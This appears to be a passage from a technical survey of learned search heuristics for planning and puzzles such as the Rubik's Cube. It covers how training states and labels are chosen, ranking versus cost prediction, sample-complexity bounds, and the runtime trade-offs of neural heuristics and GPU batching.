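Bettker and colleagues separated the effect of the training states from that of their labels. They chose seven tasks small enough to list every state (between 46,000 and 638,000) and trained networks on 1% of the states. They used the same states with two kinds of label, the exact cost and the number of backward steps that had led to the state. They then counted how many states greedy best-first search expanded with the learned heuristics.

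| Source of states | Average true distance | Average label from backward steps | Expansions, exact labels | Expansions, backward-step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 4.2 | 5.1 | 133 | 257 |
| Depth-first search | 11.5 | 103.5 | 40 | 177 |
| Random walks | 8.8 | 43.3 | 29 | 61 |
| Breadth-first search, then random walks | 9.1 | 44.4 | 28 | 56 |

The source of the training states and the accuracy of their labels both affect the number of expansions. Exact labels at least halved the expansions for almost every source of states. But states from random walks, with labels about five times too high, still led to fewer expansions than states from breadth-first search with exact labels (61 against 133). Breadth-first search covers only the area around the goal, where the average distance to the goal is 4.2, compared with 12.2 in the whole state space.

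The labels from backward steps are easy to improve because each is the cost of a real plan, so it can be too high but never too low. If a state occurs twice, the program keeps the lower label. If an action leads from one sampled state to another, the program lowers the first state's label to the action's cost plus the second state's label if that is lower, and repeats this until no label changes. Stopping the walks earlier also helps. A walk of 200 steps is much longer than needed in a Blocksworld task whose furthest state is 24 steps from the goal. Bettker and colleagues estimate a suitable limit by dividing the number of possible facts by the average number of facts an action changes. Together these measures cut the average label error from 33.5 to 1.6.

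Bettker and colleagues' most surprising improvement was to add random states with a label one higher than any other in the training set. When these states made up 20% of the training data, expansions fell from 39 to 30, although the heuristic's average error over all states doubled. The high label was essential, because the search needed about 3,200 expansions when the same random states got labels between 1 and 5. Bettker and colleagues think that high labels steer the search back towards states like those in the rest of the training data, but they have not tested this explanation.

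On 3,150 larger tasks, the combined improvements raised mean coverage from 42.1% to 73.2%. The FF heuristic, a classical estimate that ignores the facts that actions make false, reached 85.5%. The benchmark favours FF somewhat because it consists of variants of tasks that FF had solved within 15 minutes. Speed explains only part of the difference, since FF still solved 81.2% when limited to the same number of expansions as the network. Every version of the network still did poorly on Rovers, with coverage of about 15% compared with 85.5% for FF.

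### Exact, found and bootstrapped costs

An exact label requires an optimal planner, which usually limits the training set to small tasks. It takes less computation to run any search that finds a plan and label each state along it with the plan's remaining cost. Like the depth of a scramble, this cost is only an upper limit on the true distance. If a plan contains a detour that adds ten steps, the labels of all states before the detour are at least ten too high, while those after it may be exact.

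Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues use costs of this kind in a loop that trains on solved tasks and then attempts harder ones. Ferber and colleagues applied the same idea to planning in 2022, with up to 28 hours for sampling and training. On the tasks that Bettker and colleagues also used, Ferber and colleagues' method had a mean coverage of 45.4%, compared with 72.8% for Bettker and colleagues' backward sampling, which took at most two hours of preparation. In Storage, however, Ferber and colleagues' method solved 89% of tasks and backward sampling solved 22%. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different hardware and time limits.

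A *bootstrapped* label needs no plan. It is the lowest sum of step cost and network estimate among a state's successors, as in Sahay's targets but without the reduction. DeepCubeA used such labels to train on billions of cube positions without solving any of them. Only the step cost in the label is known, so any error in the network's estimate passes into the label.

Suppose a chain leads from A to B to C to the goal, and each step costs 1. The network's estimates are correct except at C, where it returns 5 instead of 1. Each round calculates all three labels from the previous round's estimates.

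| | A, B, C if the network learns every label | A, B, C if it keeps returning 5 for C |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Initial estimates | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 5 |
| After round 1 | 3, 6, 1 | 3, 6, 5 |
| After round 2 | 7, 2, 1 | 7, 6, 5 |
| After round 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 6, 5 |

In the left column, the error moves back one state per round and then disappears, as it does in a table that stores each state separately. A network may behave as in the right column if it is rarely trained on C or cannot distinguish C from states further away. The single error at C then becomes a lasting error of 4 at all three states.

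Underestimates spread more easily than overestimates because the label uses the lowest sum. If a state has two successors that are both 5 steps from the goal and the network estimates 3 for one and 7 for the other, the label is 4 instead of 6. This can create a large region where every estimate is far too low, called a *depression region*. A search that enters one may expand most of it before trying states outside it.

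### Searching ahead to calculate a label

*Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) replaces the single-step update with a short search. From a sampled state, the program runs a search of 10, 50 or 100 expansions guided by the current network. It then labels every state in the search graph with the lowest sum of the path cost to an unexpanded state and the network's estimate at that unexpanded state. The graph can contain cycles, so the program calculates the labels with a shortest-path algorithm that works backwards from the unexpanded states.

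The states from these searches also resemble those the heuristic will later evaluate, including states in small regions of low estimates that random sampling may rarely find.

On the chain, a search from A that reaches the goal corrects all three labels immediately. But a search that stops at C gives A the label 2 + 5 = 7 in a single round, so a longer horizon can spread an error faster. A search with a longer horizon also takes the minimum over more estimates, so it is more likely to pick one that is too low.

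Hadar and colleagues compared three methods: single-step labels on sampled states, as in DeepCubeA; single-step labels on states from the short searches; and the full method. All three used the same network and the same sequence of sampled states, and each was run three times. On the Rubik's Cube, each training run took 10 to 12 days.

- On the cube, the DeepCubeA method solved only 68.8% of the test positions when the search expanded one state at a time. Using states from short searches, but still with single-step labels, gave the best results and generated about a hundredth as many states. Adding the longer labels made the results worse.
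- On the 35-tile puzzle, nearly every method eventually solved all the positions. The full method learned fastest, and a horizon of 10 worked slightly better than 100.
- On 7 × 7 Lights Out, the DeepCubeA method solved between 4.7% and 13.2% of positions, and the full method usually did best. The original DeepCubeA solved this puzzle reliably, so the amount of training or other settings probably explain part of the gap.

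In every puzzle, then, changing the states helped, while changing the labels helped in two of the three.

One position of the 35-tile puzzle illustrates a depression region. The bottom right corner is three moves from finished, but three tiles in the top left corner have to swap places. The empty cell therefore has to travel to the top left corner and back, which takes at least 17 moves. The network trained with the DeepCubeA method estimates 3.1 moves, while the networks trained with short searches estimate between 14.6 and 16.3.

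### A weighted A* search that trains its own heuristic

The short searches of Hadar and colleagues need not reach the goal. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, instead let weighted A* try to solve whole training tasks of different sizes. A graph neural network estimates the cost of taking each action and then continuing to the goal. The program repeats these steps for up to 12 hours:

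1. Choose a training task. It most often picks tasks that it has solved with unnecessary expansions, less often those it has solved without any, and least often those it has not solved.
2. Search with weighted A* (w = 2) for up to 60 seconds.
3. Label the actions the search tried. On a plan, the label is the plan's remaining cost or the bootstrapped label, whichever is lower. Actions into dead ends get a fixed high cost, and all other actions get bootstrapped labels.
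4. Train the network on these labels and return to step 1.

The plan costs stop overestimates from spreading. In the chain, a single plan from A caps the labels at 3, 2 and 1, whatever the network returns for C. When Aichmüller and colleagues removed this cap, mean coverage without search over ten domains fell from about 59% to 50%, and coverage in Spanner fell from 97% to 36%.

They tested the network both by always taking the action with the best score and by using the network in weighted A*. Each test had a limit of one hour or 10,000 expansions. One of their baselines was LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner that does not use learning.

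| Test tasks solved (%) | Best action, no search | Weighted A* | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 61 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 33 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 77 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 100 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 79 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 13 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Mean of all ten domains | 62.0 | 47.1 | 62.5 |

In Blocksworld, the network trained on tasks with at most 29 blocks and solved every test task without search, including one with 488 blocks. However, this was the best of five training runs, which averaged 83% with a standard deviation of 24 points. Two other learned planners solved 98% of the same tasks. One of them, Distincter, trains on exact costs and skips states that are symmetric to ones already seen. It averaged 65.5% over the ten domains, so the self-training loop has no clear overall advantage over exact labels, but it doesn't need an optimal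 planner to supply them. A version of the loop that collected its data with AlphaZero's tree search averaged only about 15%.

The loop cannot start learning if it never finds a plan. On the 24-puzzle, it never reached the goal during training and solved no test tasks. Orseau and Lelis solved this puzzle with a similar loop, but theirs increased the search limit after failures and used a faster network.

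Spanner also shows that the optimal plan may be the wrong thing to imitate. Picking up every spanner on the way is wasteful but works in tasks of any size, while an optimal plan picks up only as many as it needs. Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that training on Spanner became unstable because the labels pushed the network away from the simple strategy of picking up every spanner.

### Learning a cost that cannot fall below a known bound

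Researchers disagree about what the network should learn, even when the labels are good. In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) point out that training with squared error amounts to assuming that the true distance follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every state. Such a distribution gives some probability to distances that an admissible heuristic has ruled out, such as a distance of 8 when LM-cut returns 10.

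They therefore cut off the distribution below LM-cut's value l and rescale the rest so that its probabilities add up to one. The network outputs an average μ and a spread σ for the uncut distribution, and the loss, apart from a constant, is

(h* − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ + log [1 − Φ((l − μ)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The last term removes the penalty for probability that the network puts below l. During the search, the heuristic is the average of the truncated distribution. For l = 10, μ = 9 and σ = 2 this is about 11.3, while simply raising the 9 to the lower bound would give 10. The result is never below LM-cut, but it can be above the true distance, so it is not admissible.

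Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained on states from optimal plans and tested greedy best-first search with at most 10,000 evaluations per task. In one set-up, the network learned the spread and predicted a correction to the FF heuristic. The other set-up used a fixed spread and did not use FF.

| Tasks solved (%) | FF alone | Normal, with FF | Raised to LM-cut, with FF | Truncated, with FF | Normal, no FF | Raised to LM-cut, no FF | Truncated, no FF |
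|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 84 | 85 | 88 | 79 | 50 | 55 |
| Ferry | 82 | 91 | 91 | 98 | 1 | 57 | 58 |
| Gripper | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Visitall | 86 | 97 | 98 | 98 | 82 | 100 | 100 |

With FF, the truncated distribution was best or tied for best in every domain, but most of the gain over FF alone came from learning a correction, regardless of the distribution used. Without FF, the lower bound turned poor results into good ones in Ferry and Gripper but apparently made results worse in Blocksworld, where they varied widely between runs. The search also has to compute LM-cut in every state, and a limit on evaluations doesn't account for the time this takes.

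### Learning only the order of states

Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* that training should target the order of the estimates directly, because greedy best-first search uses only that order. They object that squared error on solved tasks ignores states off the plan, and that the huge labels needed for dead ends can make training unstable. A heuristic trained to rank states only has to place dead ends after the states on the plan.

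Suppose the best plan goes from S through A and B to the goal G. Two other actions lead to detours, one from S to X and one from A to Y.

| | S | A | B | G | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Heuristic 1: exact on the plan | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Heuristic 2: correct order | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 0 | 900 | 600 |

Heuristic 2 is wrong by up to 997, yet greedy search expands S, A and B and then selects the goal. Heuristic 1 has no error on the plan, but with it the search expands X before A. If X leads to thousands of states with estimates below 2, the search expands all of them before it expands A. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a cost heuristic has zero training loss but gives wrong estimates for the states next to the plan.

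To train a ranking, the program compares each state on an optimal plan with the previous state and with the previous state's other successors. Chen and colleagues note that those other successors may be just as good, since a task can have several optimal plans. Their preferred version therefore requires a strict improvement only over the previous state and allows ties with the other successors. Unlike some ranking losses, it also does not force the differences between states to be close to a fixed size.

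The evidence favours ranking states over predicting their costs for greedy search. Chrestien and colleagues found ranking better on all eight problems they tested. With the same WL features, Chen and colleagues solved 520 of 900 tasks by ranking and 502 by predicting costs. On numeric versions of the domains, ranking solved 66 more tasks with WL features but only 7 more with graph neural networks. In *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, Hao, Trevizan and colleagues say ranking does better because many orderings of states lead greedy search quickly to a good plan, while predicting h* aims for just one of them.

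### Why A* needs more than an order

A* adds the estimate to the path cost, so the size of the differences between estimates matters as well as their order. Suppose the search has reached two open states, P at cost 1 and Q at cost 4. P is 4 steps from the goal, and Q is 2 steps from it. With the true distances, A* expands P (1 + 4 = 5) before Q (4 + 2 = 6) and finds the plan of cost 5. Multiplying every estimate by ten keeps their order but gives P a value of 41 and Q a value of 24, so A* expands Q first and returns the plan of cost 6. Dividing every estimate by a hundred keeps their order and keeps the heuristic admissible, but A* then searches almost as if it had no heuristic.

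A ranking loss for A* has to compare values of g + h. This makes the differences between estimates meaningful, but it does not make the heuristic admissible.

Following a policy requires less of the network than either search does, because the network only has to compare the actions available in one state. *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning* (Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network to rank actions.

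Aichmüller and colleagues give this difference as one reason why weighted A* guided by their network often solved fewer tasks than the network did without search. The network processes all the actions of a state together and learns to compare them, but nothing in its design makes scores from different states comparable. On training tasks, the scores were accurate enough to guide weighted A* almost perfectly. On much larger tasks, they became unreliable for comparing actions across states sooner than for comparing actions within one state. Their other reason is the number of actions in the test tasks. In the hardest Childsnack task, the start state alone has more than 46 million.

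## Estimating how many training examples are needed

A heuristic trained on too few examples can do well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. *Sample complexity* is the number of training tasks needed to make this unlikely. For search heuristics, the proven bounds on this number are often far above what people use in practice, mainly because the bounds assume almost no connection between the estimates for different states.

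### What the theory compares

Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search*, study tasks that share n states and a goal but may differ in their start, actions and costs. The tasks are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The heuristic is a table with one number per state. A performance measure, such as the cost of the plan or the number of expansions up to a cutoff of H, gives each search a value between 0 and H.

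The theory compares the average of this measure over N training tasks with its expected value on a new task. For a single table chosen in advance, the two are usually close. But training picks a table because it did well on those N tasks, so a guarantee that the two are close has to hold for every possible table at once. The more freely the table can adapt to particular tasks, the more training tasks this guarantee requires.

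### Pseudo-dimension

*Pseudo-dimension* measures this freedom. Given N tasks and a threshold for each, every heuristic produces a pattern of N yes-or-no answers, according to whether it scores below the threshold on each task. The heuristics *shatter* the tasks if, for some choice of thresholds, they can produce all 2^N patterns. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of tasks they can shatter.

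The smallest case of a construction by Sakaue and Oki has two tasks and six states: S, 1, 2, 3, R and the goal G. Every action costs 1. In both tasks, S leads to 1, 2 and 3, and R leads to G.

- In task X, state 1 leads to R, while 2 and 3 lead straight to G.
- In task Y, state 1 leads nowhere, 2 leads to R, and 3 leads straight to G.

The shortest plan has two steps in each task, and a plan through R has three. Let the threshold be 2.5 steps for both, and let h(3) = 5 and h(R) = h(G) = 0. Greedy search then gives these plans:

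| h(1) | h(2) | Plan in X | Plan in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 steps, through 3 | 2 steps, through 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 steps, through 1 | 2 steps, through 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 steps, through 2 | 3 steps, through 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 steps, through 1 | 3 steps, through 2 |

All four combinations of good and bad results on X and Y occur, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 2. The same construction with n states shatters n − 4 tasks, for both A* and greedy search.

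If the pseudo-dimension is P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the training average and the expected value differ, for every heuristic, by at most the order of

H · √[ (P · log(N/P) + log(1/δ)) / N ].

To bring the difference below ε, it is enough to have on the order of

(H²/ε²) · (P · log(H/ε) + log(1/δ))

training tasks. "On the order of" hides a constant factor. Halving the error takes about four times as many tasks, while a smaller δ adds little because δ appears only in a logarithm. The range H can matter a lot. If the measure is the number of expansions with a cutoff of 10,000, and the average has to be right to within 100, then H²/ε² alone is 10,000.

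### Why greedy search needs fewer examples than A*

Shattering N tasks requires at least 2^N heuristics that behave differently. Greedy search with a fixed tie-breaking rule depends only on how the heuristic orders the n states, so at most n! heuristics behave differently, and N is at most log₂(n!), which is O(n log n). For the six states above, 6! is 720 and log₂(720) is about 9.5, so the pseudo-dimension is between 2 and 9.

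For A*, the path costs matter too. In the earlier example with P at cost 1 and Q at cost 4, A* expands P before Q when h(P) − h(Q) is below 3. The path costs, and therefore this threshold, may differ on another task or later in the same search. Each threshold defines a surface in the n-dimensional space of tables. The surfaces divide the space into regions, and all tables in the same region produce the same search. M surfaces create at most roughly (eM)^n regions, so the pseudo-dimension is at most about n · log M.

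The bound for A* therefore depends on how many path costs are possible. With equal action costs, each pair of states has about 2n switching points, so M is about n³ and the bound is O(n log n). With arbitrary costs, a state can have up to (n − 1)! different path costs. Sakaue and Oki come close to this number by connecting every pair of states and giving the actions costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that no two routes to a state cost the same. Then log M is about n log n, and the bound is O(n² log n). Nobody has proved that A* needs the extra factor of n, since the best lower bound is proportional to n.

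### Abstractions, networks and changing goals

Futuhi and Sturtevant assume that all actions cost the same and that tasks differ only in their start state. Their bound for a table of n values is the same as the earlier one. The bound improves if the heuristic depends only on an abstraction with m states, because the table then has m free values instead of n.

| Search and heuristic | Pseudo-dimension at most on the order of |
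|---|---|
| Greedy search, any table | n log n |
| A*, any table | n² log n |
| A*, at most d successors per state | n² log d |
| A*, whole-number costs up to c | n log(nc) |
| A*, equal costs | n log n |
| A*, equal costs, abstraction with m states | m log n |
| A*, equal costs, network with a fixed number of possible outputs | n, or m with an abstraction |
| A*, equal costs, network with L hidden layers and W weights | LW log(U + k) + W log(kb(L + 1)) |
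| The same network with changing goals | LW log(U + k) + W log(kbn(L + 1)) |

In the last two rows, U is the number of hidden units, k is the number of possible estimates, and b is the number of states needed to describe one task. The row above them applies to any heuristic that gives each of n states one of k estimates, whether it is a network or a table of whole numbers. There are only kⁿ such heuristics, so N is at most n · log₂ k.

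The network bounds with W, by contrast, depend mainly on the size of the network. Unlike a table of n numbers, a network can also take the goal as an input. Allowing any of the n states to be the goal only adds a factor of n inside a logarithm. Futuhi and Sturtevant take b from a search guided by the true distances, which is a weakness because a worse heuristic may lead the search to other states. Counting all n states instead would cover this, and n would still appear only inside logarithms.

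If the user only cares about excess plan cost, the general n² log n bound for A* is higher than necessary. The two limits on excess cost described earlier, the sum of inconsistencies and the largest overestimate on an optimal path, have a pseudo-dimension of O(n log n), even when costs are arbitrary. The sum of inconsistencies is also easier to minimise in training than the excess cost, because it is a convex function of the table's values.

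### A worked estimate for the Rubik's Cube corners

The corner abstraction of the Rubik's Cube has 88,179,840 states and distances of up to 11. Suppose the measure is the largest overestimate on an optimal path, and its average should be right to within 0.5. Without constants and logarithms, the number of training tasks is

(11 / 0.5)² × 88,179,840 = 484 × 88,179,840 ≈ 42.7 billion.

The required 42.7 billion training tasks are 484 times the number of states. Tasks in this setting differ only in their start state, so there are about 88 million different tasks. Anyone able to solve 42.7 billion tasks could instead solve every different task once and would not need a statistical guarantee.

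The network bound lowers the estimate, but not below the number of states. The corner network takes up 1.89 MB at two bytes per weight, so it has about 945,000 weights. If it has six hidden layers, for example, LW is about 5.7 million and the estimate falls to about 2.7 billion tasks. That is 31 times the number of states, and including the logarithms would raise it further.

These bounds are more useful for comparing designs than for deciding how much training data to collect. Replacing the whole cube with its corners divides the number of free values by about 490 billion, which no increase in training data could match. The bounds also show that halving the error should take four times the data, and that a lower cutoff on the performance measure makes its average easier to estimate.

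Checking one finished heuristic takes far fewer tasks than guaranteeing all possible ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 893 new tasks are enough to estimate the same measure to within 0.5 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many states or weights there are. This holds only if the builder has not used these tasks for training or for choosing between models.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also measured how the gap between training and expected performance changes with the number of training tasks, N. On the corner abstraction, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the bounds, because the average performance of a single fixed heuristic approaches its expected value at the same rate. The result also does not show whether the required number of tasks grows with the number of states.

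### How many examples people use

Planning researchers often train on about a hundred small tasks per domain. In *Return to Tradition*, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024) used at most 99 per domain. They gave an optimal planner 30 minutes for each task and trained on the states along the plans it found. Aichmüller and colleagues used 100 tasks per domain, 70 for training and 30 for choosing the final model. But they searched these tasks repeatedly for hours, so their network learned from far more states than one would expect from the number of tasks.

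Puzzles with a fixed goal take many more training examples. The network in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* was trained on about 8 billion cubes, including repeats. Its successor DeepCubeA used 10 billion, in a million rounds of 10,000 cubes each. Hadar and colleagues used about 10 billion examples for the cube and the 35-tile puzzle, and about 1 billion for Lights Out. Ten billion examples cover at most one in 4.3 billion of the cube's positions.

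Some claims of needing less data depend on what counts as an example. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network to predict the last move of a random scramble, so that a search can undo the scramble move by move. Takano counts each scramble as one example, but the network learns from the state after every move.

| Puzzle | Scrambles | Moves per scramble | Training states | DeepCubeA's examples |
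|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 2 billion | 26 | 52 billion | 10 billion |
| 15-puzzle | 100 million | 80 | 8 billion | 10 billion |
| 7 × 7 Lights Out | 10 million | 49 | 490 million | 10 billion |

Counted in states, Takano's method used five times as much data as DeepCubeA on the cube and only slightly less on the 15-puzzle, but it still saved data on Lights Out. A count of states isn't a perfect measure either, because DeepCubeA also evaluates each state's neighbours to calculate its label. On the cube, Takano's method found a shortest solution for 69.6% of test positions, compared with 60.3% for DeepCubeA as published and 65.0% for a later version.

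Programs with much less training can also solve the cube, though not as well. *Contrastive Reinforcement Learning of Symbolic Reasoning Domains* (2021) describes a program that trained for 10 million steps and solved all 100 test cubes. Its solutions averaged 39.4 moves, compared with 21.6 for DeepCubeA. The training methods also differ, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports using 48 million scrambled cubes to train each program.

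The counts are high partly because the data is easy to generate. A program can scramble a cube with almost no compute, so there is little reason to stop generating examples while the network is still improving. Exact planning labels are much harder to get.

### Why a hundred tasks can be enough

A table needs a separate entry for every state, and learning one state's value doesn't help predict the others. A model with built-in structure uses the same few numbers for every state. In the earlier lift example, with w passengers waiting and r aboard, the true cost is 2w + r if trips between floors have zero cost. A model of the form a·w + b·r has only two unknown numbers, a and b. Two training examples, one with w = 1 and r = 0 and the other with w = 0 and r = 1, determine both, and the formula is then correct for any number of passengers.

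In the counting argument for greedy search, if the heuristic is a weighted sum of d features, the switching surfaces lie in d dimensions instead of n, and the pseudo-dimension is at most on the order of d log n. The tasks don't need to share the same states. For 108 features and tasks of up to 10²⁰ states, the bound is about 16,000, compared with more than 10²⁰ for a table.

But 16,000 is still a lot. To estimate the share of solved tasks to within 10 percentage points, the bound would require about 1.6 million tasks, again ignoring constants and the remaining logarithm. Structure therefore explains much of the gap between theory and practice, but not all of it. The rest probably remains because the bound covers the worst possible distribution of tasks and every choice of weights, including those no sensible training method would produce.

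*Return to Tradition* also suggests that less flexible models can have an advantage when there is little data. Its models have between 108 and 23,202 parameters, while the graph neural networks it compares them with have between about 54,500 and 74,600. All of them guided greedy search on 900 test tasks.

| Heuristic | Tasks solved out of 900 |
|---|---|
| Linear models on WL features, two versions | 491 and 502 |
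| Non-linear model on the same features | 238 |
| Linear model on features of pairs of objects and facts | 328 |
| Graph neural networks, three versions | 365 to 413 |
| FF heuristic, no learning | 430 |

The non-linear model and the pair features can express more heuristics than the linear models on ordinary WL features, yet they solved far fewer tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In Miconic, the linear models solved all 90 test tasks, while the non-linear model solved 30, which is the number of easy tasks. The pair features also solved fewer tasks because they take longer to compute and ran out of memory in Floortile.

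### When test tasks are larger than training tasks

All these bounds assume that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Planning benchmarks are designed to break this assumption. In the competition benchmark that Aichmüller and colleagues used, the largest Childsnack training task has 51 objects and an example plan of 33 steps, while the largest test task has 1,326 objects and a plan of 879 steps. The largest Sokoban grid is 11 × 11 in training and 99 × 99 in testing.

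If the training distribution contains no task with more than 51 objects, even a million training tasks would guarantee good average performance only on tasks up to that size. Success on larger tasks, such as the 488-block task that Aichmüller and colleagues' network solved, depends on whether the learned rule happens to be correct at every size.

A model that uses WL features has a weight for each pattern it saw in training and ignores all others. A floor with twelve waiting passengers produces a different pattern from a floor with eight. If no training task had twelve passengers waiting on one floor, that pattern adds nothing to the heuristic estimate, however much work those passengers require. More training tasks of the same size would not fix this, but a few larger ones might.

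A model that reports its own uncertainty may give some warning of errors in its estimates. One of the linear models in *Return to Tradition* outputs a standard deviation with each estimate. Across solved test tasks of all sizes, the correlation between this standard deviation and the actual error at the start state was between 0.83 and 1.00 in the nine domains with enough data. Part of this correlation arises because both numbers tend to be larger for larger tasks. Among easy tasks alone, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.93. The figures also exclude unsolved tasks, where a warning would matter most.

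It is safer to test directly whether a heuristic works on larger tasks than it was trained on. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) uses one test set of new tasks within the training sizes and another of larger tasks. For example, it trains on 4 to 7 blocks and uses 9 to 17 blocks for the larger tasks. If a heuristic fails on new tasks within the training sizes, more examples of the same kind may help. If it fails only on the larger tasks, the builder should try larger training tasks or a different model.

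Some properties can be proved instead of estimated from a sample. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a set of rules for each domain that tells a search which actions to try. A checker then finds quantities that must keep falling, which proves that no run can continue forever. In Spanner, one such quantity is the number of loose nuts plus a count of locations still reachable, and it falls whenever the worker picks up a spanner, walks on or tightens a nut. The proof holds for every task in the domain and shows that the length of a run is at most polynomial in the number of objects.

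The proof guarantees that runs terminate, but not that they end at a goal. To test whether they do, Drexler and colleagues check the rules on the training tasks and have a second program look for tasks on which the rules fail. The language model then uses those tasks to revise the rules. The final rules solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, but unlike termination, this success rate is only measured on a sample.

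## Choosing a model that is fast enough to help

As with the admissible heuristics discussed earlier, better estimates can make a search slower if they take too long to compute. If a builder trains a model once and uses it on N tasks, the average time per task is

E · t + T / N,

where E is the number of expansions per task, t is the time per expansion (including the evaluation of the successors), and T is the time it takes to gather data and train.

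Suppose a search with a classical heuristic needs 1,000,000 expansions at 10 microseconds each, or 10 seconds in total. A network reduces this to 10,000 expansions, a hundredfold cut, but each one takes 2 milliseconds, two hundred times as long. The search now takes 20 seconds. Even ignoring training time, the network would have to cut the expansions by a factor of more than 200 to make the search faster.

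Borelli, Gerevini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heuristic Functions with Graph Neural Networks for Numeric Planning*, measured both sides of this trade-off on tasks whose states contain quantities as well as facts. They compared a graph network with a strong classical heuristic. These are averages over the tasks that both solved:

| Domain | Expansions, classical | Expansions, network | Time, classical | Time, network |
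|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 6,273 | 216 | 3.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Farmland | 235 | 853 | 1.2 s | 22.3 s |
| Fo-Farmland | 531,201 | 56 | 52.1 s | 2.1 s |

In Counters, each expansion took about 130 times as long with the network as with the classical heuristic, but the network reduced the number of expansions only 29-fold. In Fo-Farmland, a variant that is hard for classical heuristics, each expansion took almost 400 times as long with the network, but the classical search needed about 9,400 times as many expansions. Over nine domains, the network solved 75 of 180 tasks and the classical heuristic solved 79. Part of the network's slowness probably comes from the planner around it, which was written in Python.

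Training time matters less in planning than in puzzles. The graph networks that Chen and colleagues used as baselines trained in 34 to 77 seconds on average, or less than a second for each of a domain's 90 test tasks. For the Rubik's Cube, ten days of training divided among a thousand cubes adds 14 minutes to the time for each cube. Gathering labels for the planning networks can take much longer than training them, because it requires optimal plans for the training tasks.

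### Evaluating states in batches

A graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate a large batch of states in much less time than it would need to evaluate them one by one. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Cost-Bounded DFS*, measured the gain with a parallel version of IDA*, an algorithm that repeats a depth-first search with a higher limit on f each time. To isolate the effect of batching, they ran an untrained network on the states but guided the search with values from a pattern database. These are average times over 50 positions:

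| States per batch | Rubik's Cube | 15-puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 100 s | 16.80 s |
| 8 | over 100 s | 3.97 s |
| 80 | 58.07 s | 0.94 s |
| 800 | 5.46 s | 0.54 s |
| 8,000 | 3.46 s | 0.71 s |

With large batches, running time grows more slowly than network size. On the cube, a network 68 times as large took only three times as long.

Batching can reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose the GPU needs 20 milliseconds for a batch of 1,000 expansions. The network's 10,000 expansions then take 0.2 seconds instead of 20, while the classical search still takes 10. But the batched search can expand a state only after an earlier batch has generated it, so it needs at least one batch for every step of the plan. If the plan has 500 steps and every batch takes 20 milliseconds, the batched search takes at least 10 seconds, which is no faster than the classical search.

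Batching also changes the order of the search. *Batch-weighted A\**, the algorithm behind DeepCubeA, removes the B best states from the open list at once. Hadar and colleagues note that with B = 1 and full weight on the path cost, it is ordinary A*. As the heuristic improves, more of each batch is wasted. If the heuristic is perfect and the only plan has 20 steps, the search expands 20 states with B = 1 but may expand almost 20,000 with B = 1,000. It also has to store all the extra successors.

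IDA* uses far less memory because it stores only the paths it is currently exploring. But to fill a batch, each processor thread has to work on many branches and switch between them while it waits for the GPU. Memory use then grows with the depth of the search, the number of threads and the number of branches per thread. Some of these branches contain states that an ordinary search would not expand. On the 15-puzzle, increasing the batch size from 80 to 8,000 states raised expansions by 23%, which helps explain why the largest batch was slower than a batch of 800.

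A batched search can lose its guarantee of an optimal plan if it stops too early. The proofs for A* assume that the open list always contains a state on an optimal path, and that the search selects the state with the lowest f. In a batched search, the state on an optimal path may still be waiting for evaluation, or a goal may leave the open list in the same batch as states with lower f. The program should therefore keep the best plan found so far, evaluate every waiting state, and stop only when no open state has an f lower than the plan's cost.

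*Non-Blocking Batch A\* (Technical Report)* (2022) combines a slow network with a fast admissible heuristic, so the search doesn't have to wait for the network to evaluate a state before expanding it. The plan's cost stays within a chosen factor of the optimum.

Even with batching, a network may lose to a simple table. Futuhi and Sturtevant also compared trained admissible networks with compressed pattern databases of the same size:

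| Heuristic and search | 15-puzzle | Rubik's Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Table, ordinary IDA* | 8.2 million expansions, 4.23 s | 2.1 million, 5.84 s |
| Table, parallel IDA* | 10.5 million, 1.21 s | 2.2 million, 2.74 s |
| Network, batched IDA*, one GPU | 0.78 million, 13.11 s | 1.0 million, 8.06 s |
| Network, batched IDA*, two GPUs | 0.77 million, 11.78 s | 1.0 million, 5.11 s |
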